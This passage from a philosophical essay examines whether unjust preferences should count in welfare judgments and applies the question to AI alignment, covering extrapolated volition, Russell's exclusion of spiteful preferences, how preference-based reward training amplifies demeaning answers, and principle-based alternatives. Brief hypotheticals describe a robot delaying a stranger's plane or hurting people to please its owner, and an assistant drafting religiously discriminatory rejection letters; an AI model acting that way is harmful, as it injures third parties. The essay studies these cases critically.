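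Heathwood's theory still doesn't quite produce Rawls's verdict on slavery. The mild slaveholder wants his income to pay for his children's schooling, so in this theory the schooling adds to his welfare and the income itself does not. There is nothing base about wanting one's children to learn to read, and by the usual tests of character he may even deserve to fare well. To leave his satisfaction out of the value of the outcome, Heathwood would have to consider the slavery that paid for the schooling as well as the desire for it.

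Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, also defends a desire theory, and writes that if a man wants to push unsuspecting pedestrians in front of buses, it is better for him if he does. The theory concerns only what is good for him. Bruckner adds that a person must be able to explain what he sees in the thing he wants, so that others can understand its appeal. This condition rules out some pointless habits, but any slaveholder could meet it by citing his profits. Rawls requires a principle that the slaveholder and his slaves could both accept, which is a much harder condition to meet. The slaveholder can easily make his slaves understand why he wants their labour, but he can't offer them such a principle.

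(Heathwood himself thought the simple theory was probably false, for a different reason. Derek Parfit had imagined meeting a stranger on a train and wanting his illness to be cured. If the stranger recovers years later, and you never hear of it, it is hard to believe that your life has gone any better.)

### Sobel's dilemma

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asked whether well-being, if it depends on preferences, is what morality should attend to at all. Someone could prefer the preservation of 10,000 acres of rain forest to an important boost to her career without supposing that saving the forest would do her more good. A theory that links well-being to preferences has to decide whether satisfying that preference counts toward her well-being.

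If all her preferences count towards her well-being, then by choosing the forest she has chosen what is best for her. Self-sacrifice becomes impossible, because whatever a well-informed person prefers on the whole is by definition in her interest. Sobel thought this was especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by how much good they produce, because they ask people to sacrifice their own well-being when doing so produces more good overall. Counting every preference also rewards people who care mostly about themselves and penalises generous people, such as Ng's second person, whose concern for her neighbour left her with a welfare of 2 instead of 7.

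If only some of a person's preferences count towards her well-being, self-sacrifice is possible. But then her well-being leaves out much of what she cares about, and she may ask why other people should promote the concerns that count and ignore the rest. Sobel thought much of the appeal of promoting people's well-being came from assuming that it was the same as what mattered to them.

Sobel proposed an autonomy principle, under which each person, once well informed, should decide where to put the weight that morality gives her. The woman could put all her weight behind the forest. Dworkin's case of Sarah also looks different under this principle. Sarah's admirers could give her their weight, but they would have none left for themselves, so nobody would count for less than his share.

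Sobel thus accepts the third claim in cases where the first is false. He holds that the forest doesn't benefit the woman, but that her wish gives others a reason to preserve it. Heathwood described the opposite case, a terrorist whose success benefits him but gives nobody else a reason to help. If both are right, we can know whether something benefits a person and still know very little about whether others should bring it about.

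The autonomy principle doesn't exclude unjust preferences. It gives each person an equal say in what to promote, which is a kind of fairness, but it doesn't limit what a person may use that say to demand of others. A segregationist may use his entire say to promote a white school, and a persecutor may use his to promote persecution. The principle doesn't fix this fault in consequentialism, though Sobel didn't claim that it would fix every fault people find there.

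### The tyrant who dies content

On an older and more drastic view, immoral success doesn't benefit the person at all. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao, in *The Good in Happiness* (2014), trace something like this view to Plato and Aristotle, and also find it in the English philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot wrote that "there is a kind of happiness which only goodness can achieve," and denied that a Nazi who had run a death camp and escaped to Brazil could be truly happy there, however contented he felt.

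Foot's point goes further than Kant's or Ross's remarks on undeserved happiness, since they could grant that a wicked man was happy and regret it. If one extends her point from happiness to well-being, a utilitarian can easily agree with Rawls and remain a welfarist. If the slaveholder's income does him no good, the utilitarian has no benefit to him to count. But the utilitarian would then be building justice into utility, which Rawls had objected to in 1958.

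A tyrant might seize power at forty, rob and kill as he likes without fear or remorse, and die in his sleep at eighty-five, adored by his grandchildren. Would his crimes have benefited him? Few parents would want such a life for their child, which seems to favour Foot. Heathwood's explanation is that parents want their children to be good people as well as to have high welfare.

Two common judgments seem to assume that unjust gains can benefit the person who gets them. People say that a tyrant got away with his crimes, but it is hard to see what he got away with if they brought him nothing worth having. Most people would also say that an honest official gives something up when she refuses a bribe that would have paid for a house by the sea. If unjust gains are worthless to those who get them, she gave up nothing of value to her, and she deserves no more admiration than someone who turns down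 spoiled fish.

The slaves' complaint raises a similar problem. They object partly that the slaveholder takes advantage of them, and Rawls's test of reciprocity is whether a practice takes advantage of anyone. This objection would make little sense if the slaveholder gained nothing. A defender of Foot's view could reply that he takes money and labour, which are advantages in the same sense as Rawls's primary goods, whether or not they make his life go better. This reply is fair in the slaveholder's case but helps less with the tyrant, because people mind both that he held the treasury and that he enjoyed himself.

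The view also needs a limit on what wickedness spoils. If it spoils everything in a man's life, the tyrant gets no benefit from his grandchildren's affection or from a painkiller, which is hard to believe. If it spoils only the satisfactions he got unjustly, a tyrant with enough innocent pleasures may have had a good life, and the view loses the reassurance that made it attractive.

So it seems more plausible that the tyrant did benefit. That wouldn't weaken Rawls's conclusion, because even if owning slaves makes a slaveholder better off, everyone else can still have no reason to allow it.

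### Whether people call a contented wrongdoer happy

Psychologists usually define happiness as frequent pleasant feelings, few unpleasant ones, and satisfaction with one's life. Many philosophers have thought that everyone uses the word this way. Feldman, quoted in the 2014 paper, suspected that only philosophers, and people whose linguistic instincts philosophers had spoiled, used "happy" to mean anything more.

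Phillips and colleagues tested this in six studies, five of them new in 2014. They concluded that ordinary speakers consider a person's state of mind, as the psychologists do, but also judge it morally. Very roughly, people call someone happy if he feels good when he ought to.

*True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) reported five further studies. In the first, 294 people recruited online and 299 recruited through academic mailing lists read about a janitor, a nurse or an uncle. Based on their answers, 324 participants were classed as non-researchers, 140 as researchers and 129 as experts on happiness. The character either lived a morally good life, for example by helping students or caring for sick children, or did things such as cheating on a spouse or killing children. Both versions described the character as having the same feelings, with plenty of pleasant emotion,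 little unpleasant emotion and great satisfaction with life. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character was happy.

Some participants read one version and others read both. Among those who read only one, the experimenters excluded 45 who didn't accept that the character felt good, rarely felt bad and was satisfied. The remaining 269 rated the good characters as happier, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 28.71, p < .001). In an earlier experiment, from 2011, the gap between good and bad characters was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The effect appeared even among researchers who study happiness.

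In the other studies, the team tested alternative explanations for the effect. They found evidence against the idea that people are reluctant to call a bad person happy because they like to believe the world is just, and against a more general bias of the same sort. Moral judgements also affected ratings of happiness but not ratings of similar emotions, so participants didn't seem to be assuming that the wicked characters felt worse.

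But participants may have been assuming something else about these characters, such as that a nurse who kills children must be badly disturbed, however cheerful she feels. Later work summarised by the Cognitive Science Society suggests they were. In two experiments, people judged that immoral characters had less inner harmony, but were willing to call a bad person happy when they thought he was at peace with himself. If that is right, morality affects whether people call someone happy mainly by changing what they believe about his state of mind, and most people would probably call the tyrant happy, since he was at peace to the end.

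Ordinary usage also treats happiness and well-being differently. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), a blog post by a co-author of the early research, describes an experiment by the philosopher Dan Haybron in which participants read about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is a catastrophe. They said that he was happy but lacked well-being. In the experiments on immoral characters, participants were asked about happiness, so the results don't show whether people think wrongdoing benefits the wrongdoer. The post also reports that moral judgements affect whether people call someone "happy" but not whether they call someone "unhappy", which would be odd if people simply thought that the wicked are miserable.

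Experiments like these can refute a philosopher who claims that everyone uses "happy" in his sense. But even a perfect survey couldn't show whether the tyrant's crimes made his life better, still less whether anyone else had a reason to be glad of it. The stories were also about killing and adultery, and people might give quite different ratings to someone who draws a comfortable income from a practice that all his neighbours accept.

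### People who want too little

Injustice also changes what its victims want. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he never wanted them. He called such preferences adaptive. Sen argued in the same decade that people who have always been poor or dominated often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what they might get, so measuring how far their desires are satisfied can understate their deprivation. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. The women there earned less than the men for heavier work and had no hope of promotion, but Jayamma didn't protest because she saw this as the way things were.

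Excluding unjust claims does not help people like her. In the earlier society of 90 slaveholders and 10 slaves, each slave lost 15 from slavery. Suppose that after years in which nobody escapes, the slaves want freedom so weakly that a count of their preferences shows a loss of only 1 each. With the holders' gains excluded, the total for slavery would be −10 instead of −150, and an abolition that cost taxpayers 20 would seem not worth the money. If the slaves came to prefer servitude, even slightly, the total would favour slavery with the holders' gains still excluded.

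The same process works in reverse on slaveholders, inflating their wishes. A planter who has had servants since birth may mind washing his own shirts more than a slave minds washing them for him. Excluding unjust claims takes the planter's inflated wishes out of the count, but it can't add the wishes the slave is missing.

Heathwood's theory can partly deal with this, because it compares whole lives and not just present wishes. Suppose that a slave wants very little and gets it, for a welfare of 3. If she were free, she would come to want much more. Her satisfied desires would have a total intensity of 12 and her frustrated ones a total of 8, for a welfare of 4, so freedom would be better for her even though she doesn't now ask for it. But if the totals were 11 and 9, her welfare would be 2, and she would be better off as a slave. Heathwood remarks in a footnote that someone who will never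 be able to afford fine dinners is probably better off keeping a taste for mashed potatoes. This is sensible advice for a person who can't change her situation, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whether to change it for her.

Rawls avoids the difficulty because he doesn't derive justice from what people living under a practice want. In his argument, a slave has a *ground* for complaint whether or not she complains, and people behind the veil of ignorance don't know what they have learned to do without because of hardship. Scanlon's objective standard also helps, since food and safety are urgent for the slave even if she has stopped asking for them. It can correct for people who are resigned as well as for the man with the monument.

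Any such correction risks overruling people who know what they want. Elster distinguished the fox, whose wishes shrink without his noticing, from a person who deliberately trains herself to want less. A nun who has given away everything she owned may want as little as a widow whose relatives have taken everything from her, and both might decline the offer of a house. The nun has no complaint, but we can see that the widow has one only if we know what her relatives owed her.

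## 2004–2026: how unfair preferences enter the objectives of AI systems

An AI system that learned what people want by watching them would treat the nun and the widow alike, since both turn down the house. It would also learn what the slaveholder wants. Anyone who builds such a system to satisfy people has to decide whether it should act on everything it learns. Two well-known proposals address this question directly, while the method companies use to train chatbots mostly settles it by default.

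### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asked what goal people should give an AI system far more powerful than themselves. He distrusted any short list of moral principles that programmers might write down, so he wanted the system to work out what humanity would want.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In another sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition. He then extended the idea well beyond simple mistakes, proposing that a system should work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The system should act where those wishes agree.

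Yudkowsky tested the idea on a wish to kill. Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. Looking into Fred's mind, the system finds that he really hates Steve and has made up the rest. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concluded that the murder is no part of Fred's volition, so killing Steve would not even count as helping Fred. (He added that he would refuse to do it in any case.)

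Harsanyi needed a separate rule to exclude the preferences of a calm, well-informed sadist, whereas Yudkowsky excludes Fred's wish by appealing to another of Fred's own wishes. Yudkowsky's approach resembles Sen's suggestion about the prude who doesn't want his disgust to decide what other people read.

Extrapolation works less well for a man with no such second wish. A different Fred might hate Steve, approve of hating him and go on approving after years of reflection. His desire to kill would then survive the extrapolation, and only other people's opposition could stop the system from acting on it. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, and that the system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In the society of 90 slaveholders and 10 slaves, the slaves might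 therefore win, but they would win because they cared more or because the slaveholders were confused. A strong, settled preference among the slaveholders would count heavily against them.

Yudkowsky hoped that few such preferences would last. He pointed out that slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and he wanted the system to project moral growth far enough ahead to identify the present-day practices that people will one day find as horrifying as slavery. This prediction about human psychology may be correct, but Yudkowsky wrote that he was not sure extrapolation would bring out the best in human nature. If it does not, his procedure has no principle that rules out the slaveholder's wish.

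Yudkowsky came closest to such a principle when he answered an imaginary critic called Dennis, who says that fairness requires Dennis to own the world. He replied that even a completely selfish person who can't substitute his own name for Dennis's should want the programmers to ignore such arguments. This closely resembles Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing their own place in society. However, Yudkowsky used this reasoning to defend taking everybody's volition into account, and did not apply it to the content of those volitions.

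The essay described work in progress. Two days after drafting it, Yudkowsky declared it obsolete and moved the rules about agreement out of the core of the proposal, leaving humanity to decide whether it wanted them once it had a say.

### Russell on sadism, envy and pride

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed an objective closer to people's current preferences. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argued that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine does not adopt the preferences it learns as its own. A robot that cooks for vegetarians learns not to cook meat for them but may still grill a steak for the neighbours.

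A robot that serves only its owner can do a lot of damage. In Russell's example, Harriet has two engagements on the same evening, so her robot, Robbie, arranges a computer fault to delay the plane of someone she is due to meet. If Harriet were sadistic, the harm would be worse, because Robbie would look for ways to hurt people and report back so that she could enjoy their suffering. Russell therefore wanted the machine to count everyone's preferences equally, and he adopted both Harsanyi's theorem and his exclusion of malicious preferences.

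To explain the exclusion, Russell divided each person's utility into two parts, the person's own well-being and a share of other people's. If W stands for well-being and Alice cares about Bob to degree c, then

U(Alice) = W(Alice) + c × W(Bob)

If Bob cares only about himself, the sum that Robbie maximises is

W(Alice) + (1 + c) × W(Bob)

When c is positive, Alice's kindness gives Bob extra weight. A negative c, which Russell called negative altruism, makes Bob count for less than one person, such as 0.6 when c is −0.4. If ten people each dislike him with a c of −0.2, his weight falls to 1 − 2 = −1, and Robbie increases the total by making him miserable. Setting every negative c to zero restores Bob's weight to 1. The formula therefore supports Dworkin's argument about Sarah's admirers, at least for hostile feelings. Russell kept friendly feelings, which Dworkin and Harsanyi, in his later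 work, removed.

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from the same year, Russell (2019) wrote "Zero out negative-altruism preferences" and listed sadism, pride and envy as examples. He was more hesitant about pride and envy in the book. He used "envy" to mean unhappiness at the gap between someone else's well-being and one's own, and "pride" to mean pleasure in a gap that favours oneself. Both have the same mathematical effect as sadism, because each makes one person gain when another does worse.

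But preferences about how one compares with others are far more common. Russell repeated a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was fairly happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. People also want many things, from medals to accents, partly because others lack them. Russell worried that such preferences might be essential to self-esteem, so a machine that ignored them could miss a large part of what people live for.

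He also thought envy would be hard to separate from affection. Suppose Bob is better off than Alice. She cares about him to degree 0.5 and envies him to degree 0.2, so that

U(Alice) = W(Alice) + 0.5 × W(Bob) − 0.2 × (W(Bob) − W(Alice)) = 1.2 × W(Alice) + 0.3 × W(Bob)

Bob's well-being matters to Alice exactly a quarter as much as her own. Another Alice, who cares to degree 0.25 and feels no envy, would make all the same choices. A machine that deletes envy ought to treat the two women differently, but it can't tell them apart if it learns only from their choices. Sadism is easier to detect when it is strong enough to make c negative overall, though affection could mask a milder case in the same way.

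Russell said that ordinary greed is not negative altruism, since someone who takes part of Bob's share of the pie to eat it is merely selfish. His exclusion of negative altruism therefore has the same gap as Harsanyi's, and the slaveholder's income still counts. Russell also remarked that sensible people today would not want to copy the preferences of second-century Romans, who watched gladiators die and based their economy on slaves. He used this to argue that machines should follow the preferences of living people and adjust as these change. A machine built on that plan in Rome would have followed Roman preferences and counted the slaves' wishes too, but whether it supported slavery would have depended on the totals, as Bentham's judgment did.

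The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restated his three principles and argued that people can't spell out their values, so they need technologies that respond to those values "whatever they are". A designer who gives some preferences zero weight has already ruled out some values. Russell recognised this and called it putting a cautious thumb on the scales of justice.

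### From 70 votes to 4,800 to 1

Neither proposal describes how companies train chatbots. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says the dominant approach treats human preferences as an adequate stand-in for human values and then tries to match those preferences. In its best-known form, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, which scores any answer by how much people would prefer it. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

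To turn choices into scores, engineers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater chooses A is

P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and one can work backwards from the choices to the gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose someone asks about a minority group, and answer A demeans the group while answer B is fair to it. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted score for A is higher than the score for B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

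During training, engineers reward the system for high scores and penalise it for moving away from how it behaved at the start, since a system that chases scores without restraint tends to produce nonsense. If the penalty has weight k, the best the system can do is to follow the rule

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(gap / k)

If the system was at first equally likely to give either answer and k is 0.1, the odds become e^8.5, or about 4,800 to 1.

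| Raters who choose A, out of 100 | Gap in reward | Odds of A after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 0.04 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 7 to 1 |
| 70 | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

Even a system that began by giving the fair answer a thousand times as often would end up giving the demeaning one nearly five times as often. These figures assume that training reaches the exact optimum and that each score depends only on these 100 choices. In practice, engineers stop training earlier and a reward model fits many questions at once, so the odds in a real system are unlikely to reach 4,800 to 1. Training still shifts the system toward the demeaning answer, however, and amplifies the preference expressed in the choices.

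The score doesn't measure which option is better, even by a utilitarian's standard. The formula describes a single person who chooses a little erratically and is more likely to pick an answer the more she prefers it. In a crowd, a figure of 70 per cent could come from 100 people who all slightly prefer A, or from 70 who always want it and 30 who can't bear it. Both crowds give the same gap of 0.85. The 30 dissenters' loss of almost all their influence would not be a fair objection on its own, because a utilitarian also picks the better option every time, however narrowly it wins.

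Now suppose that each rater does choose as the formula describes. For 70 of them, A is better by 1. The other 30 belong to the minority, and for them A is worse by 15. The 70 choose A about 73 per cent of the time and the 30 practically never do, so A wins about 51 of 100 comparisons and gets the higher score. But the sum of the gains and losses is

70 × 1 − 30 × 15 = −380

and Bentham would have rejected A without hesitation. Raising the minority's loss from 15 to 150 would hardly change the score, because a person who already rejects an answer every time can't reject it any more often. Pooled comparisons, unlike Bentham's sum, put a ceiling on how much each loss can count.

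A rater who picks the demeaning answer is also choosing for other people, since the system may give the same answer to anyone who asks, including members of the minority. In Dworkin's terms, the rater's preference is partly external. Rawls would see the raters as helping to settle a shared rule, and would ask whether they would accept that rule if the answer were about them.

### The Borda count

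Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when engineers pool comparisons from people who disagree, the resulting scores rank answers as a Borda count does, at least when raters compare every pair equally often. In this voting method, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option, and the option with the most points wins.

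A third answer can then change the order of the first two. Suppose the system could also refuse to answer, and the raters rank the possibilities like this:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | Demeaning answer | Refusal | Fair answer |
| 30 | Fair answer | Demeaning answer | Refusal |
| 25 | Fair answer | Refusal | Demeaning answer |

The fair answer beats each of the other two by 55 to 45, for a total of 110 points. But the demeaning answer gets 45 points against the fair one and 75 against the refusal, for a total of 120. Its score is therefore higher by about 0.14, and at the same penalty weight the trained system prefers it to the fair answer by about 4 to 1. If the raters had never seen the refusal, the system would have preferred the fair answer by 7 to 1.

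The raters have not changed their minds. The 45 hostile raters dislike the fair answer so much that they rank it below no answer at all, so it loses points, while many of the others accept the demeaning answer as their second choice. The method therefore violates independence, in the sense used earlier.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who the rater is or which instructions he was following. They proposed fitting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that a wide range would reveal disagreement. When they tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the resulting chatbot was harder to trick into giving harmful answers. However, a wide range doesn't show which side is being unfair. An answer that insults a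 tenth of the raters could have the same range as one that a tenth of them resent for treating others decently.

Later work found more faults. Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and proved that the usual fitting method can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Kaplow and Shavell's complaint about principles of fairness therefore applies to a method that gives fairness no weight. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, showed that the average satisfaction a trained system delivers can fall far short of the best it could have delivered, and that the shortfall can depend on which pairs of answers the raters see. A method based on head-to-head contests has a much better guarantee. It would pick the fair answer in the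 table above, but in the original case it would still pick the demeaning answer, which 70 of 100 raters prefer.

### Whose preferences reward models carry

All these results take the raters as given. In 2022, OpenAI reported that about 40 contractors had supplied the comparisons for its InstructGPT models, and that they agreed roughly 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI then released the system to the public. Those figures are now dated, but they show how few people's judgments can determine a score that engineers treat as human preference.

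More recent studies examine the reward models themselves. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and colleagues (2025) put value-laden questions to ten openly available reward models and recorded the score for every possible one-token answer (a token, roughly a word, is the unit of text that these models process). Models trained for similar purposes differed substantially, and some gave low scores to words for particular identity groups. The researchers suggested that this might be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If raters keep rejecting insults aimed at a group, a model may come to penalise any mention of the group. The attempt to exclude those insults would then have harmed the people it was meant to protect.

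*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions that reward models score highly with those of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Instructing a model to take the perspective of a particular group was not enough to correct this.

Both studies measure the scores but not the reasons for them, so they can't show how much of a bias came from the raters and how much from the text the model was first trained on. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because no change to the raters would remove a prejudice the model had already learned from that text.

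The people an answer affects may also have no part in the process. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that one can't say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. He thinks a system could pursue a perfectly specified goal transparently and still serve one group at another's expense. His example is software that predicts crime from past arrests. If the police have arrested people unfairly, the software repeats the pattern, and the communities it harms have the least power to correct it. He concludes that better engineering alone can't settle whose interests count, because that is a question of governance. A reward model fitted only to slaveholders' choices would be an extreme case. Excluding unjust preferences would not repair it, because the slaves' preferences would still be missing.

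Raters' instructions also matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers confuse what a person prefers, all things considered, with whether an answer meets a particular standard. A rater may find a cruel joke funny and still report correctly that it is cruel. His amusement affects the score if he is asked which answer he prefers, but if he is asked which answer treats people with respect, he leaves it out himself, much as Goodin thought people do when they have to defend their wishes in public.

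### Three remedies

Suppose 70 of a developer's 100 raters prefer a demeaning answer, and she decides it shouldn't win. She could drop some of the comparisons, give some raters more weight, or add a rule that overrides the result. In Goodin's terms, dropping comparisons filters preferences, while adding the rule limits outcomes.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could encourage spite, meaning a desire to harm others for its own sake, and avoiding training tasks that reward a system for beating its rivals. The authors consider the objection that a less spiteful system might be easier for others to exploit, but don't think it reverses the case for their proposal.

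To filter by motive, the developer has to know why raters chose as they did. Suppose 40 of the 70 enjoyed the insult, while the other 30 liked the answer because it was shorter and clearer. Dropping the 40 leaves a tie at 30 to 30. But motives are hard to judge from behaviour. In Russell's example, Harriet slaps her daughter in a moment of frustration, and an observer could easily mistake the slap for cruelty. Like the mild slaveholder, the 30 who wanted clarity bear nobody any ill will, but what they chose still demeans people. Rawls's test would exclude their choice of this answer but not their wish for clarity. The developer could do something similar by writing an answer that is both clear and fair, then asking the raters again.

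Deleting comparisons also leaves a gap in the data. A reward model scores every answer, including kinds that no rater has judged, based on similar answers in its training data. If raters rewarded sarcasm in other comparisons, the demeaning answer may still score well after the developer has removed every comparison that mentions it. Rawls did not face this problem when he excluded a satisfaction, because nobody was going to estimate its value from other cases.

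Reweighting keeps every comparison but counts some raters more than others. If all 10 minority raters in a group of 100 choose the fair answer, and the other 90 favor the demeaning one by 70 to 20, counting each minority rater five times produces a tie. A weight of seven makes the system prefer the fair answer by about 12 to 1, but if ten more of the others had chosen the demeaning answer, that weight would only have produced a tie. Reweighting outweighs the unjust preference without excluding it, so a larger majority can always bring it back. The extra weight also applies to questions unrelated to injustice, such as how long a recipe should be, unless the developer limits it to certain questions. It also does little for a minority whose members, like Jayamma at the brick kiln, have learned not to object.

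In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed fitting separate reward models for different groups and then training the system to do as well as possible by whichever group it serves worst. This stops a majority from prevailing by numbers alone, but it favors the worst-served group whatever its complaint. If groups are identified by their tastes, the 40 who enjoy the insult may be the group that a fair system serves worst, and the system would then be trained to please them.

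An absolute rule against demeaning answers avoids both difficulties. Developers often find it easier to subtract a fixed amount from the score of any answer that breaks a rule, but a strong enough preference among raters can outweigh that penalty. When the demeaning answer scores 0.85 higher than the fair one, subtracting 1 makes the system favour the fair answer by nearly 5 to 1. If 90 raters had preferred the demeaning answer, the gap would have been 2.2, and the system would still favour that answer by more than 150,000 to 1 after the subtraction.

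Even an absolute rule leaves the scores as they were. An answer that insults people by implication and stays just within the rule still earns the extra reward, and training pushes the system towards answers of that kind. Filtering the comparisons would reduce this pressure, so a developer has a reason to do both. (Several companies now write down the principles they want a system to follow, which raises the question of who should choose them.)

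### The Moral Machine

The best-known conflict between a large set of comparisons and a rule concerned driverless cars. Awad and colleagues (2018) built the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also preferred to spare people of higher status, and were more likely to spare an executive than a homeless person.

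The visitors chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample. Still, their preference for sparing people of higher status tended to be stronger in countries with greater economic inequality. People who live with large differences in rank seem more willing to choose who lives by rank, and a carmaker that followed local preferences would build each country's inequality into its cars.

In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving had already issued rules that prohibit any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, sex and physical or mental constitution. Status isn't among the examples but clearly falls under the rule. The commission did allow programming that reduces the number of injuries in general. Under its rule, the preference for executives must not affect what the car does, however many people share it.

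Rawls's test supports the rule on status. Someone who might turn out to be either the executive or the homeless man has no reason to accept a principle that sacrifices the second to the first. Age is a harder case. Because everyone is young before being old, favouring children would improve everybody's chance of a long life, and people who didn't know their own age might well agree to it. The German rule forbids this preference too, which is more than fairness requires, though a simple rule may be worth having because cars can't reliably tell a small adult from a child.

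Another fault of the survey, shared by the training of chatbots, is that it made people choose between two options even if they preferred neither. When the website showed an executive and a homeless person, visitors had to choose which one would die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, also let people say that the car should treat the two equally, and most did. Many visitors who seemed to want a car that favors higher rank may have thought rank shouldn't matter but had no way to say so.

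Raters who must choose between two chatbot answers are in the same position. Suppose that 50 of the 70 who chose the demeaning answer disliked both answers and found the fair one badly written. If they could reject both, and the developer excluded those rejections from the fit, the demeaning answer would have 20 choices and the fair one 30. At the same penalty weight, the trained system would then favor the fair answer by about 58 to 1.

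## 2020–2026: fair principles in place of summed preferences in AI

The German commission began with a principle and let nobody's preferences override it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI in general. He argued that a system should follow principles that people with very different moral beliefs could fairly accept, and that these principles should determine how far it also follows anyone's preferences.

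### Why better information about preferences is not enough

Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant to write polite letters turning away every applicant of a certain religion. He has nothing against them himself, but his current tenants do, and he wants to keep those tenants. The letters are exactly what he meant to ask for, so an assistant that understood his intentions better would still write them. This problem is different from the familiar worry that machines will follow instructions too literally, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold.

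Gabriel thought it was unclear why preferences that a machine infers from what people do, instead of what they say, should have any authority. People want things that harm them, and some want others to suffer. People also have preferences about how others behave, even in private, and a system that counts these automatically may restrict other people's freedom. Those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. Gabriel concluded that a system guided by preferences could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

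Inferring goals from behaviour is also difficult in practice, because many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, as with the two versions of Alice, only one of whom was envious. Behaviour also reveals little about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies.

An AI system could instead follow the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned well. Gabriel replied that somebody must then decide how to correct people's actual preferences, so the system no longer learns its goals just by observation. He also pointed out, following Hume, that people can be well informed and reason well whatever their aims, even if they want to harm others.

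Gabriel was more sympathetic to promoting people's objective interests, such as health, shelter and education. He thought a system should not act against human interests. But stealing may be in someone's interest even though he isn't entitled to steal, and an account of interests doesn't provide a way to settle conflicts between people. This is the same gap discussed earlier, between what benefits a person and what others have reason to do for him.

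Principles can fill that gap while leaving people plenty of freedom. Gabriel's example was Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they like unless they harm somebody else. An assistant that followed it would help the landlord choose curtains for the hallway, however odd his taste, because his wishes count within limits that the principle sets independently of them.

Gabriel warned that such limits might be hard to build. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, which resembles a utilitarian's attempt to produce the most good. Rights are hard to express as part of such a total. For example, when the developer in the earlier example subtracted a fixed penalty from demeaning answers, a large enough majority of raters could still outweigh it.

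### Three ways to choose the principles

Gabriel looked for fair ways to choose principles for AI and discussed three. He preferred this to having developers try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if they found it, he argued, they couldn't convince everyone, and they would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagreed.

The first is to look for principles that people already share. He thought human rights were promising, because some people support them on religious grounds, others as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others because they promote welfare. He preferred worldwide agreement to agreement within a single society, partly because an oppressive practice may have wide support where it exists. If agreement within one society were enough, a slaveholding society could align its AI systems with slavery.

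However, people may agree on words but disagree about what they mean. Gabriel cited a review of 84 documents on the ethics of AI, which found agreement on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but interpretations of these principles varied. The largest share of the documents came from companies and private industry, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

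The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thought people behind it would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. They might also insist on human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off, which for a global technology means the poorest people in the world.

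A ban on actions that benefit nobody wouldn't stop the landlord, since he benefits. The veil of ignorance can exclude his request more directly, because someone who might turn out to be an applicant would have little reason to accept a principle that lets machines help landlords turn people away for their religion.

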